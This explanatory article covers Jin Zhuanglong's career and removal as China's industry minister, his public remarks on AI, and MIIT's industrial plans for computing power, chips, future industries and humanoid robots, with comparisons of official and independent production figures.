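# Jin Zhuanglong on AI industrial policy and safe development

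## Who Jin Zhuanglong is and what his ministry does

Jin Zhuanglong (金壮龙, born March 1964) is a Chinese aerospace engineer and former politician. From July 2022 he led the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which promotes and regulates manufacturing, telecoms, electronics and software, including much of China's AI industry. He became minister four months before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. He stopped appearing in public in December 2024, a month before the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, the model that made the lab famous abroad. He lost his posts in early 2025, and in October 2026 the Communist Party confirmed that it had expelled him.

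### From missiles to the ministry

Jin earned his first degree, in winged missile design, from Beihang University in Beijing in 1986. He received a master's from the Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology in 1989 and, much later, a doctorate in industrial economics from Fudan University. In 1989 he started as a technician at the Shanghai Aerospace Bureau, part of the state space industry, and by January 1998, aged 33, he was running it.

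The next year he moved to the bureau's parent group, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, and in 2004 he joined the government. He was secretary-general and later deputy director of the commission that oversaw the defence industries, and also deputy head of the national space agency. From 2005 he helped prepare China's project for a large passenger aircraft. When the state founded the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) in 2008 to build it, Jin became general manager. He became chairman in 2012.

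In 2017 he left COMAC for the office of the central commission for military-civilian integration, a Party body that tries to move technology between the defence industry and the civilian economy. He was the office's executive deputy director until he went to MIIT. These jobs were in large state engineering programmes, most of them with a military side, and none was in computing or AI.

### Removal and expulsion

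The ministry's previous head, Xiao Yaqing, came under investigation in July 2022 and, according to Bloomberg's *China abruptly replaces tech czar behind AI and chip push* (2025), lost his post for taking bribes. On 29 July 2022 Jin became Party secretary, the head of the Communist Party group that leads the ministry.

His own removal came in stages. On 28 February 2025, as Ma (2025), in *Li Lecheng appointed Party secretary of MIIT*, reported, Li Lecheng replaced him as Party secretary. Li had until then been governor of Liaoning province. Jin kept the title of minister for two more months, since only the national legislature can take it away. Ouyang (2025), in *Li Lecheng appointed minister of MIIT*, reported on 30 April 2025 that Li had that post too. The dates matter for anything that carries the ministry's name:

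| Period | Jin's position | How the evidence counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2022 to December 2024 | Led the ministry and appeared in public | His speeches and articles are his own public statements; ministry documents are collective work issued under him |
| December 2024 to 28 February 2025 | Held his posts but was out of sight | Ministry documents are weak evidence, since his part in them is unknown |
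| 28 February to 30 April 2025 | Minister in title only | Ministry documents belong to Li's leadership |
| After 30 April 2025 | No post at the ministry | Ministry documents serve only for comparison |

The ministry gave no reason for the change in February 2025, and Bloomberg could not tell whether corruption was involved. An official charge appeared on 29 October 2026, at the end of a four-day meeting of the Party's Central Committee. The legal news site 法治网 published the communiqué as *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026). In it, the committee adopts a report by the Party's discipline inspectors on Jin's "serious violations of discipline and law" (严重违纪违法) and confirms an earlier decision by the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, to expel him. 新浪科技's *工信部原党组书记、部长金壮龙被开除党籍处分* (2026), a short news item on Jin, repeats this wording and adds only his former titles. Neither text dates the Politburo's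 decision or describes what he did.

The communiqué applies the same standard wording to 34 people, including a former top general, a former securities regulator and a former Party chief of Xinjiang, so it cannot be read as a description of Jin's conduct. Expulsion is a Party penalty, not a criminal conviction.

MIIT responded the next day. According to 凤凰网's *工业和信息化部传达学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神* (2026), a reprint of the ministry's notice, the ministry's Party group "resolutely" supported the expulsion. The group told officials to learn from the case, keep in step with the Party centre and hold firm against corruption. It did not criticise any of Jin's policies. At the same meetings it told the ministry to keep making manufacturing intelligent, green and integrated, which suggests it was not rejecting the course he had followed.

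No source here connects the charge with AI policy. Bloomberg's headline comes closest by putting "AI and chip push" next to the dismissal, but the article gives no cause.

The South China Morning Post placed Jin's removal within a widening set of corruption investigations in the defence sector, where he had spent much of his career. The communiqué is consistent with that reading. It also lists Lei Fanpei, Yuan Jie and Yu Jianfeng, who had run state groups in space, missiles and nuclear power, and Jin had once been deputy general manager of Lei's group. However, their appearance on the same list does not prove that their cases are connected.

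Other explanations concern the purge as a whole and don't depend on anything Jin did at MIIT. Hu (2026), in *The Fifth Plenum*, written for a magazine that campaigns on religious liberty, counted 17 civilians and 16 military officers among the 33 people expelled. The communiqué named 34 people, but one kept his Party membership. Only 162 of the 205 full members elected in 2022 attended the plenum. Analysts cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026) thought the expulsions were meant to clear the way for Xi Jinping to extend his rule at the Party Congress in 2027, while supporters of the campaign credit it with cleaner government.

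### Who runs the ministry now

As of early December 2026, the ministry has no minister. The last one, Li Lecheng, became Party secretary of Anhui province in September, an ordinary career move, unlike Jin's exit. A presidential order of 6 November then removed him as minister and named no successor (中国网, *中华人民共和国主席令（第九十一号）*, 2026). On 27 November the ministry held a meeting to brief its officials on recent corruption cases in its own ranks. Its notice of the meeting lists a vice minister, Ke Jixin, as chair (工业和信息化部, 2026).

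One recent appointment bears on AI. 央广网's *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026) announced in September that Yu Xiaohui had become a vice minister. Yu used to run the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry's research institute for telecoms and the digital economy.

### What MIIT can do, and what it leaves to others

MIIT dates from 2008 and ranks sixth among the departments of the State Council, China's cabinet. It is best known for its plans, such as Made in China 2025, a programme to move Chinese industry into advanced manufacturing. A working group of 150 people spent more than two years drafting that plan before the State Council approved it. Many of the ministry's plans are more modest "guiding opinions", which set goals and tasks. These do not bind companies as a law does, but they have force because officials and state funds follow them.

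Some of that money passes through the ministry. With the Ministry of Finance, it manages the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state's main vehicle for investing in chip companies. It also approves investment projects in industry, communications and information technology.

The ministry supervises product standards and leaves much of the drafting to CAICT. Setting standards is slow, technical work, but it gives MIIT a say in how a product works before anyone sells it. In December 2025, after Jin's time as minister, MIIT set up a committee on standards for humanoid robots, covering algorithms, components and safety, according to *工信部*, a running list of ministry news on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

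The ministry's strongest power is issuing permits. Telecoms equipment needs its certification, and new car models need its approval. Since 2023, when Jin was in charge, apps in Chinese app stores have needed its approval too. The ministry can also act against products already on sale. According to DoNews's summary of its report on the third quarter of 2025, it said it had ordered changes to 1,970 apps and the removal of 76.

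On AI, however, MIIT shares the field:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads on online content and on generative AI services offered to the public.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology leads on research.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, leads on the economy as a whole and on how large investments fit together.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces the competition law, which MIIT has no power to do.

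A company that launches a chatbot therefore answers to the CAC for its chatbot's answers, and deals with MIIT over telecoms licences, apps and technical standards. If Jin said little about false or politically unwelcome chatbot answers, the simplest explanation is that another agency handled them.

The division of labour also leaves MIIT with the jobs of both promoting and regulating the same industry, which can conflict. The ministry previously had both jobs for tobacco. It oversees the state tobacco monopoly, and it was also responsible for tobacco control until a 2018 reform gave that job to the health authorities. MIIT still has both jobs for AI, at least for industrial uses.

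### How to read a Chinese minister

A Chinese minister does not speak for himself as a politician with his own voters might. MIIT's account of a Party study session on 17 November 2026, 工业和信息化部 (2026), sets out the rules unusually plainly. The ministry stands at the "first kilometre" of carrying out the Party centre's decisions and must carry them out in full. Its leaders must decide major matters collectively and report important ones upward for instruction. The session took place long after Jin had left, but the rules are much older and applied to him too.

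Much of any minister's speech is therefore set phrases. One that matters for AI is "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The October 2026 communiqué contains it twice, although that document is about Party discipline and has nothing on AI, and the phrase was in use years earlier. A minister who calls for both AI growth and AI safety may believe in both, but the pairing alone does not show that he does, because he would have been expected to say it anyway.

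A minister still has some room for his own emphasis. He can decide which tasks come first and how long he spends on each, choose examples and factories to visit, and answer unscripted questions from journalists and foreign guests. An engineer who had built aircraft might well emphasize different things from a former provincial governor. It is useful to compare Jin's statements with the Party's central documents and Li Lecheng's speeches. Wording that appears in all three is standard official language, while a point that only Jin made, and made more than once, is more likely to be his own. Even such a point may not be his, because officials draft most of what a minister reads out.

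### Two meanings of "safe and controllable"

The set phrase *anquan kekong* (安全可控) is usually translated as "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable", but the English hides an ambiguity. *Anquan* covers both safety and security, and the phrase has two quite different uses. It can describe technology that no foreign government or supplier can cut off or tamper with. It can also describe an AI system that behaves safely and stays under human control.

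Two cases from 2026 illustrate the two concerns, although the accounts of them do not contain the phrase itself. On 14 September a vice minister, Xin Guobin, met industry officials from eleven provinces. According to 钛媒体's *工信部召开部分省份工业经济运行座谈会，提出把促进工业经济平稳运行摆在更加重要的位置*, the meeting called for faster growth of the AI industry and for *anquan* throughout industrial development, innovation and international cooperation, so that supply chains keep running. The concern here is that factories could be unable to get parts, or companies unable to get chips. The same passage includes a call for deeper involvement in the global division of labour, so it does not amount to a call for self-sufficiency.

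The other case is advice that MIIT issued in March 2026 on OpenClaw, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer. DoNews summarised it as six things to do and six to avoid. MIIT advised users to give the agent as few permissions as possible, install only official versions and run it in isolation from other systems. The concern this time is software that acts on its own with too much access, whether or not the code is Chinese.

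In the ministry's everyday work, *anquan* often has a more routine meaning than either. 工业和信息化部's *全国信息通信监管工作座谈会在合肥召开* (2026) describes a national meeting of telecoms regulators on 26 November 2026 at which it meant the security of networks and data, even though the meeting also treated AI as the key technological variable for the industry.

The noun that "safe and controllable" describes is usually the best guide to its meaning. The phrase suggests independence from foreign suppliers when it describes supply chains or core technologies, and control over what the software does when it describes algorithms or agents. "Safe and controllable AI" on its own could mean either.

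## What Jin said about AI in speeches, interviews and articles

Jin made only short, scattered public remarks on AI over about two years: one conference address, an interview, part of a long article, a few answers to journalists and some passing mentions. Almost all of them are about getting AI into factories. The interview, the article and a July 2024 press conference are available in something close to his own wording. The rest are available only through news reports, which give a sentence or two and sometimes mix his figures with other people's.

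### The 2022 address in Shanghai

On 1 September 2022, about five weeks after taking over the ministry, Jin spoke by video at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, a trade fair and policy event with more than 200 exhibitors. No full text of the speech has been found. The most detailed report is China Daily's *Major AI conference kicks off in Shanghai* (2022), which quotes several people.

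Jin called Shanghai the centre of AI innovation in China. He put the country's core AI industry at more than 400 billion yuan and more than 3,000 companies, and described AI as a driver of technology, industrial upgrading and productivity. Gong Zheng, the mayor of Shanghai, put the output of larger AI companies at 300 billion yuan, and the organisers counted 110.7 billion yuan of investment in projects signed through the conference in earlier years.

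Even Jin's numbers were the ministry's standard figures. His predecessor, Xiao Yaqing, had used both at an industry conference in Tianjin that June, as Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022) reported.

Jin referred to safety once in the speech, saying the ministry would "coordinate development and safety" as it brought AI into the real economy, a Chinese term for the parts of the economy that produce goods and services, as opposed to finance. Chinese officials routinely pair development with safety, and China Daily did not report him naming any particular danger. This is still the only known time he applied the word *anquan* ("safety") directly to AI.

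### Little about AI in 2023

On 5 March 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Jin took questions in the "ministers' corridor", a short press event at the yearly session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. According to the Qingdao Morning Post (2023), the questions were about industrial growth, traditional industries and 5G. He said that industrial output had passed 40 trillion yuan for the first time, and that traditional industries, which made up more than 80% of manufacturing, had to become more high-end, intelligent and green. He also wanted breakthroughs in products such as large aircraft, machine tools and deep-sea equipment. This list fits his background as an aerospace engineer, although the ministry had been working on most of these products for years.

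Later that month, according to the China Securities Journal (2023), he promised to continue the ministry's smart manufacturing programme and to make supply chains more digital, networked and intelligent. He named integrated circuits, new energy, biomedicine and medical equipment as priority industries for cross-border coordination.

Vice minister Xu Xiaolan, not Jin, gave the ministry's address at the opening of WAIC that July. Wang (2023), in *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放*, reported her figures of 500 billion yuan for the core AI industry and more than 4,300 companies. She also promised a complete domestic chain from AI chips through software frameworks to large models. This was the first WAIC since ChatGPT's release, and generative AI was the focus of the opening session, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai*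 (2023). Xu's speech should not be quoted as Jin's, but his absence from the speakers' list is weak evidence of how much he cared about the subject, because ministries often send a deputy to such events.

Jin spoke on 20 November 2023 at a conference on 5G and the industrial internet, the networks that connect machines, factories and suppliers. China Daily's *Tech in focus to push new industrialization* (2023) reported that he promised to continue the ministry's work in this field to support new industrialization, the Party's programme for upgrading industry. The ministry also said it would cultivate leading companies and "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars. As in March, Jin was promoting the networks that AI would later run on.

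### The interview of January 2024

On 10 January 2024 the Party newspaper *People's Daily* published an interview with Jin. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, put the Chinese text online beside an English translation, as CSIS's *Constructing a Modern Industrial System Centered on Advanced Manufacturing* (2024). Asked about the ministry's main tasks, Jin gave four:

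1. Upgrade traditional industries.
2. Keep China's lead in the industries where it is already strong, such as electric vehicles, solar panels and communications equipment.
3. Build up emerging industries and "future industries".
4. Use AI to advance new industrialization.

Under the fourth task, he described AI as a "strategic technology" that was leading a new technological revolution and had already begun to prove useful in product design and manufacturing. He said it would need computing power, algorithms, models and data. Most of the remaining measures were for digital technology in general. The ministry would build more 5G networks and factories that run on them, develop smart equipment, and help small companies that were unwilling, afraid or unable to go digital.

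The translation leaves out a long sentence about large models, in which Jin says that one focus of the technology is its use in production. He argues that China should therefore make the integration of AI with manufacturing its main line of work and let practical applications drive development. He also says it should plan general and industry-specific models together, and work on both supply and demand. Without this sentence, the English version presents a broad programme for digital industry but omits Jin's views on large models.

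The omitted text contains no statement on safety. The word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", appears three times in the Chinese interview, but never under the AI task. Two uses are in a sentence on network security, and the third is in a promise to make supply chains more resilient.

Press coverage could also make AI seem more central to the interview than it was. Global Times' *China to intensify AI-led industrial transformation in 2024* (2024) put AI in its headline, although Jin placed it last of his four tasks and spent much of the interview on growth figures, research centres and small companies.

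### The long article

Jin's longest known text on AI is a section of an article on new industrialization. CSIS dates the article to 28 February 2024 and lists the ministry as its publisher. Jin has no known signed article on AI in *People's Daily* or in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal.

Jin's article *Fully Implement the Spirit of the 20th Party Congress* repeats much of the interview word for word. Both texts also use industrial statistics that stop at November 2023, so officials probably drafted them together. They are best treated as longer and shorter versions of one statement of his position, and a point that appears in both should count as only one piece of evidence of what he thought.

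In the longer version, Jin does explain why he thought AI mattered so much. He described three earlier industrial revolutions. Britain led the first with steam. Germany and the United States used the second, based on electricity, to catch up with Britain and France. Japan joined the leading countries during the third, which brought atomic energy and computers. In Jin's account, China missed all three, which left it backward and open to attack. AI was now leading a new revolution that China had a chance to join early, so on this view the main danger in AI was that China might be slow to adopt it.

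He was blunter about competition than in the interview. He wrote that the United States was constraining and suppressing China's advanced manufacturing, and that a country that advanced slowly would fall behind. In January he had called the use of large models in production "one focus" of the technology. Now he called it the most important one, and "a new area of very fierce international competition". He placed China in the world's top tier in AI and listed its advantages: large amounts of data, many places to apply the technology, a huge home market, manufacturers that needed intelligent equipment, and good digital infrastructure.

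Jin also admitted that China still had serious gaps in core technologies and that about 80% of its small and medium-sized companies were only beginning to go digital. This helps explain why so much of his AI policy is about networks, data and small manufacturers, since a specialised model is of little use to a workshop that does not yet collect data from its machines.

It is hard to judge how much of this was Jin's own thinking. The article begins with a six-part summary of Xi Jinping's statements on industrialization and presents the ministry's tasks as a way of carrying them out. Some of the AI wording was also already in use at the ministry. Xu told WAIC in 2023 that the ministry's main line was to integrate AI with the real economy, as Jin had in 2022. In early 2024 Jin named manufacturing instead. Although this narrower aim was a natural one for an industry minister, he or his staff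 chose it.

### From the legislature to the July press conference

At the 2024 session of the National People's Congress, Jin again spoke mainly about industry as a whole. China Electronics News (2024), a newspaper under MIIT, reported that he summed up China's progress in four words: complete, many, large and strong. The first three refer to China's full range of industries, number of products and size of output.

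On 8 March, according to the Asia News Network (2024), Jin announced an "AI plus" initiative to advance new industrialization, along with more research on 6G, the next generation of wireless technology. He said China would also build 5G networks and computing power somewhat ahead of demand. In an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, he called for more research in future industries such as AI and described humanoid robots as a key symbol of the coming technological revolution, Chik reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

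Jin attended the opening of WAIC on 4 July 2024, where he launched a centre in Shanghai with Gerd Müller, head of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in developing countries. The centre serves UNIDO's global alliance on AI in industry and manufacturing. According to UNIDO (2024), the alliance began at the previous year's WAIC, and the centre, a joint project with MIIT and the Shanghai government, was meant to help more developing countries benefit from AI. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) also reported the launch. UNIDO described speeches at the opening by Premier Li Qiang and Müller but mentioned none by Jin, and no text of one has been found. His part in the launch is evidence that he supported international cooperation on industrial AI, but it does not show how risky he thought the technology was.

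The next day he and two colleagues held a press conference at the State Council Information Office, the government's press office. The newspaper of 工业和信息化部 (MIIT) printed the questions and answers under each speaker's name. One journalist asked what the ministry would do for emerging industries such as AI and future industries such as humanoid robots. Jin answered that every country was planning ahead in these fields and that industry officials had to seize the moment. He said companies should move first and keep investing. In AI and other emerging industries, from new materials to commercial spaceflight, he said China should use its large home market to build leading companies that could dominate their ecosystems of suppliers, developers and customers.

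In texts from early 2024, Jin had listed AI among the future industries, alongside the metaverse and quantum information. Now he called it an emerging industry, which suggests he considered it closer to the market. But the journalist had already classified AI that way in the question, so Jin may simply have repeated the journalist's classification.

At the same press conference, the vice minister Xin Guobin spoke about combining AI with traditional industries and about 421 model smart factories. Zhao Zhiguo, the chief engineer, put China's computing power at 230 billion billion operations a second. Jin's own promises on digital technology were for small companies. He said the ministry aimed to bring digital upgrades by 2027 to all of its "little giants", the 12,000 specialised small firms it had singled out for support.

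Almost no statements by Jin about AI are documented after July. He met Apple's head, Tim Cook, in October 2024, but there is no known record of him discussing AI with Cook. In November the Hongqiao International Economic Forum in Shanghai held a session on AI and new industrialization, with speakers from companies such as Xiaomi, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree. MIIT was a co-host, and a vice minister gave the ministry's address. Jin dropped out of public view in December.

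### What he meant by safety

Jin used the word *anquan* often. What he applied it to is fairly easy to establish from the texts:

| Date | Occasion | What *anquan* referred to |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | WAIC address | AI development in general, with no danger named |
| January 2024 | *People's Daily* interview | Networks and supply chains |
| January 2024 | MIIT's work-safety committee | Accidents at work |
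| February 2024 | Article on new industrialization | Supply chains, networks, data and emergency equipment |
| July 2024 | Press conference | Industry in general, and equipment less prone to accidents |

In the article, Jin emphasized independence from foreign suppliers. He wanted supply chains that were "independently controllable, safe, and reliable", where "controllable" refers to China's control over what its factories need, not human control over an AI system.

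The section of the article on AI comes closer to technical safety. Jin called for stronger protection of industrial data and for better "application security", meaning the security of the software that factories use. These are ordinary cybersecurity concerns, and Jin discussed them together with the industrial internet, though there is a real danger that outsiders will steal data from a company that connects its machines to an AI model, or tamper with its systems. The word *anquan* (safety or security) does not appear in the next paragraph, which is about large models.

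Jin's job also included work safety. On 26 January 2024 he chaired a meeting of the ministry's work-safety committee, which reviewed the past year and set tasks for the next, according to China Electronics News (2024). At the July press conference Xin, rather than Jin, linked work safety to automation, calling for robots to replace people in the explosives industry and so protect them from an existing danger. Neither man raised the possibility that intelligent machines might create new dangers.

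Jin gave one warning about risks from new technology, which appears in both the interview and the article. He said that China's leading industries should pay close attention to "disruptive changes caused by new technological breakthroughs" and identify the "risk points". In the article he added that Chinese companies must avoid being overtaken, which makes clear that this was the risk he had in mind. He did not mention loss of control over AI, catastrophic harm, or models behaving in ways their developers did not intend in any of these texts.

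### How his colleagues spoke

Two speakers at WAIC 2024 show that senior officials could say more. Li Qiang told the opening ceremony that AI raised new problems in law, security, employment and ethics. He called for international rules to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable" and in line with human interests and values, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024). He also asked countries to protect the security and stability of supply chains, so he covered both meanings of *anquan*. Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, went further, saying that AI must always be "subject to human oversight" and that this would take cooperation between countries, according to Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024).

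Li began by recalling a letter that Xi sent to the first WAIC in 2018, in which Xi wrote that AI was giving new momentum to the economy and society and profoundly changing how people work and live. Jin said almost exactly the same at his press conference a day after Li spoke, but he then turned to the opportunity for industry, whereas Li had turned to the problems that AI was causing.

Jin's saying less about AI risk than Li and Yin does not show that he cared little about it, because they spoke in different settings. Li and Yin were speaking at an event that was also a high-level meeting on global AI governance, while Jin was answering a journalist who had asked how he would promote new industries. Other agencies were also responsible for much of the subject. The foreign ministry had its own speaker at WAIC, vice minister Ma Zhaoxu, who argued against exclusive alliances in AI.

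That division of work explains his silence on false information, copyright or international rules quite well. It is less convincing for technology that MIIT itself oversees, such as factory AI, robots and new cars, where a faulty system can injure people. The February article is the best test because its scope was not limited by a journalist's questions. It covered nine tasks, including carbon emissions, the recycling of old batteries and the spirit of China's space programme. A warning about unreliable AI in factories would have fitted easily and been within MIIT's remit. The texts therefore support a limited version of the criticism, that Jin did not make the dangers of AI part of his public case for it, even within his own field. They are poor evidence of what he believed in private or told his officials to do.

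His silence on loss of control is less unusual. Xi's first known mention of it as a risk specific to AI came in a speech at WAIC after Jin had left office, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion published by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Even after that speech, DigiChina found it unclear whether China's leaders shared the concerns of AI safety researchers abroad about models whose goals differ from those of their developers. As minister, Jin was therefore no quieter about this risk than Xi was in public, though Yin had already raised the question of human control.

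## What the ministry did to build an AI industry

Under Jin, MIIT issued three major documents on AI and related technology within four months: a plan for computing power in October 2023, guiding opinions on humanoid robots in November, and opinions on "future industries" in January 2024. The ministry was already using this method before he arrived.

### How an MIIT plan works

In July 2017 the State Council published a national AI plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). According to OpenGov Asia, one goal was a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. That December MIIT published its own action plan for 2018 to 2020, translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

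The ministry began by choosing eight kinds of product, including connected cars, drones, service robots and translation software, and setting numerical targets for most of them to reach by 2020. Face recognition had to be right more than 90% of the time in complex scenes, and translation between Chinese and English more than 85%. AI chips for data centres had to perform 128 trillion operations a second.

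The ministry next called for companies to take on set tasks (揭榜挂帅). A translator's note to MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) explains that the government lists the breakthroughs it wants, anyone may compete, and whoever succeeds wins a cash award. The ministry's 2018 call, translated by CSET as *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation* (2018), covered 16 areas. It was more selective in practice, seeking applicants that had already mastered key technologies, so the winners were likely to be companies that would have done well anyway.

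The 2017 plan also provided for pilot sites, such as more than twenty demonstration uses of service robots. It drew on existing state funds and called for local governments to invest more.

Provinces and cities then write their own plans, often with subsidies. The Guangzhou government, for example, offers up to 50 million yuan for a major new AI computing project. It also gives companies up to 100 million yuan a year in vouchers to rent AI computing.

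### What Jin's ministry kept and changed

Jin's ministry kept all these tools, along with the 2017 plan's aim of integrating AI with manufacturing. Jin pressed this aim in 2024, but the ministry had adopted it long before he did.

In 2017 the ministry backed separate products for recognising faces, speech or tumours. By 2023 it was backing computing power, large models and robots that could run on them. Many of the targets also became vaguer. It is much harder to test whether an industry has reached an "international advanced level" than whether translation software is 85% accurate.

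| Document | Issued by | Main targets | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power plan, 8 October 2023 | MIIT, the CAC's office, the education ministry, the health commission, the central bank and the state assets regulator | Computing power of 300 EFLOPS and 1,800 exabytes of storage by 2025 | 1,680 exabytes by June 2025; computing figures are hard to compare |
| Humanoid robot opinions, 2 November 2023 | MIIT alone | Mass production and two or three globally influential companies by 2025; a large-scale industry by 2027 | Mass production under way; demand uncertain |
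| Future industries opinions, 18 January 2024 | MIIT, the ministries of education, science, transport and culture, the state assets regulator and the Chinese Academy of Sciences | A hundred each of key technologies, products, leading companies, uses, standards and service organisations by 2025 | No known official tally |

### Computing power

China had 197 EFLOPS of computing power in August 2023, according to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The plan was to reach 220 EFLOPS by the end of that year, 260 in 2024 and 300 in 2025. AI computing was to make up 35% of the 2025 total, or about 105 EFLOPS.

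In August 2025 a vice minister, Xiong Jijun, said that AI computing alone had reached 788 EFLOPS by the end of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). This figure is probably not comparable with the target, which it exceeds more than sevenfold. MIIT's chief engineer had put the country's total at only 230 EFLOPS in July 2024. In May 2025 another agency, the National Data Administration, was still aiming for a total of 300 by the end of the year, according to China Daily's *City's economic engine developing rapidly and shows great promise* (2025). The most likely explanation is that officials measured AI computing using less precise calculations, which chips can do much faster. The 2023 plan did not specify a precision.

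The storage figures are easier to compare. Xiong's total of 1,680 exabytes was close to the 1,800 planned for the end of 2025.

These numbers don't measure whether anyone uses the equipment. In November 2025 CAICT, the ministry's own research institute, reported that use of AI computing centres varied widely and that centres led by local governments or state investors in particular needed to become more useful. The 2023 plan had tried to prevent this by calling for closer attention to new projects in areas where data centres were less than half full. But a national target for capacity gives local officials a reason to build whether or not they have customers.

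The ministry had also promised a call for companies to work on computing technology. It issued the call as MIIT's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025), which offered subsidies and other support for work on 22 technologies. MIIT dated the notice 18 February 2025, when Jin was already out of public view. The ministry made the promise while he was still active, but his part in the final text is unknown.

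### Chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. MIIT had wanted Chinese AI chips since at least 2017, and the controls made that goal more urgent.

In the computing plan, MIIT and its partners encouraged "independently controllable" (自主可控) technology, which Jin also called for. They called for data centres to use trusted hardware and software, and for trials of key products such as processors, graphics chips (GPUs, the main chips for training AI) and operating systems. Three months later, in the future industries opinions, the ministry called for breakthroughs in GPUs for very large computing centres that could train large models.

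These were mostly encouragements. The plan's table of targets has no quota for Chinese chips. Shanghai later set one. In March 2025, the city's economy and informatization commission aimed for more than 70% of its AI computing to be "independently controllable" by 2027. The ministry has more direct influence through the chip investment fund it helps to manage.

Jin's successor, Li Lecheng, continued the effort. He visited the AI chipmaker Cambricon in July 2025, according to Trivium China's *MIIT chief signals stronger state backing for China’s AI industry* (2025). A month later, Xiong still listed GPUs among the technologies in which China needed faster breakthroughs.

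### Future industries

MIIT's *Promoting the Innovative Development of Future Industries* (2024) is the broadest of the three documents. In it, seven bodies named six fields, including manufacturing, information, space and health, and planned to support products such as quantum computers, deep-sea mining vehicles and brain-computer interfaces. AI appears both as a field to develop, through large models, and as a tool for identifying other promising industries.

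The ministry set its targets for 2025 in hundreds but did not define "leading enterprise" or "typical application scenario", so officials could report success by publishing lists of a hundred. For 2027, it aimed for China to lead the world in some of the fields.

The document also named humanoid robots as a priority, two months after the ministry had given them a policy of their own.

### Humanoid robots, from plan to market

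In opinions issued in November 2023, 工业和信息化部 (MIIT) said humanoid robots could become the next product, after computers, smartphones and electric cars, to change how people live. The opinions divided the technical work into a "brain", a large model that perceives the surroundings and decides what to do; a "cerebellum", which controls movement; and the body and limbs. The ministry planned calls for companies, trials in factories, money from a state manufacturing fund and help for leading companies to list on the stock market. It also wanted an industry group called a "committee of 100", and it told local governments to write policies suited to their areas.

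Some local governments had already done so. Beijing's draft robot plan of April 2023 promised support for humanoids and an innovation centre for them. The city said its plan carried out earlier MIIT policies on robots, so the city and the ministry had drawn on each other's ideas. CGTN (2023) noted that other local governments had also published robot plans before the ministry's opinions. At least one company had moved before the ministry too. Fourier Intelligence had announced mass production of its GR-1 robot, as MERICS, a German think tank on China, pointed out.

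More local plans followed. Beijing's Shijingshan District aimed for more than 1 billion yuan in revenue from humanoid robots by the end of 2025, according to its government's *Core Industrial Revenue of Humanoid Robot Industry in Shijingshan* (2024). China Electronics News reported that the city of Beijing then aimed to mass-produce 10,000 robots by 2027, and that Anhui province drafted a target of 100 billion yuan in revenue from intelligent robots.

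By the end of June 2026, China had more than 400 humanoid models and had made more than 40,000 robots. Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, gave these figures that October and expected production to pass 100,000 for the year (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). Companies were testing or using robots in more than 300 kinds of setting, such as warehouses, shops and homes.

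Independent counts are much lower. The figures below are for shipments in the first half of 2026:

| Who counted | China | World | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's humanoid "Committee of 100" | More than 40,000 | About 41,000 (implied) | 97% |
| IDC, a market research firm | More than 19,000 | Nearly 25,000 | 77.9% |
| Counterpoint, a market research firm | About 19,450 from five Chinese makers | More than 22,000 | At least 86% |

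According to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), the first count comes from the kind of body MIIT had called for in 2023. The same group of companies and officials therefore helps to promote the industry and to measure it. IDC's figures are in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), and Counterpoint's are in 凤凰网's *人形机器人，进入淘汰赛* (2026). IDC and Counterpoint roughly agree, which makes about 20,000 the safer figure, although the committee may have counted more kinds of robot.

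China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) warned against comparing the committee's figure with an earlier report's 14,400 for all of 2025, because neither report explained its method. Even for a single company, the count depends on what is measured. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215.

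On any of these counts, China had met the ministry's goal of mass production by 2025. The goal of two or three globally influential companies also looks reasonable, because AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about three quarters of the world's humanoids in early 2026, by Counterpoint's figures. Unitree's revenue rose from 159 million yuan in 2023 to about 1.7 billion in 2025, and humanoids brought in more than half of its main business revenue, according to Global Times' *For the prospects of robotics, industry vitality speaks louder than skepticism* (2026).

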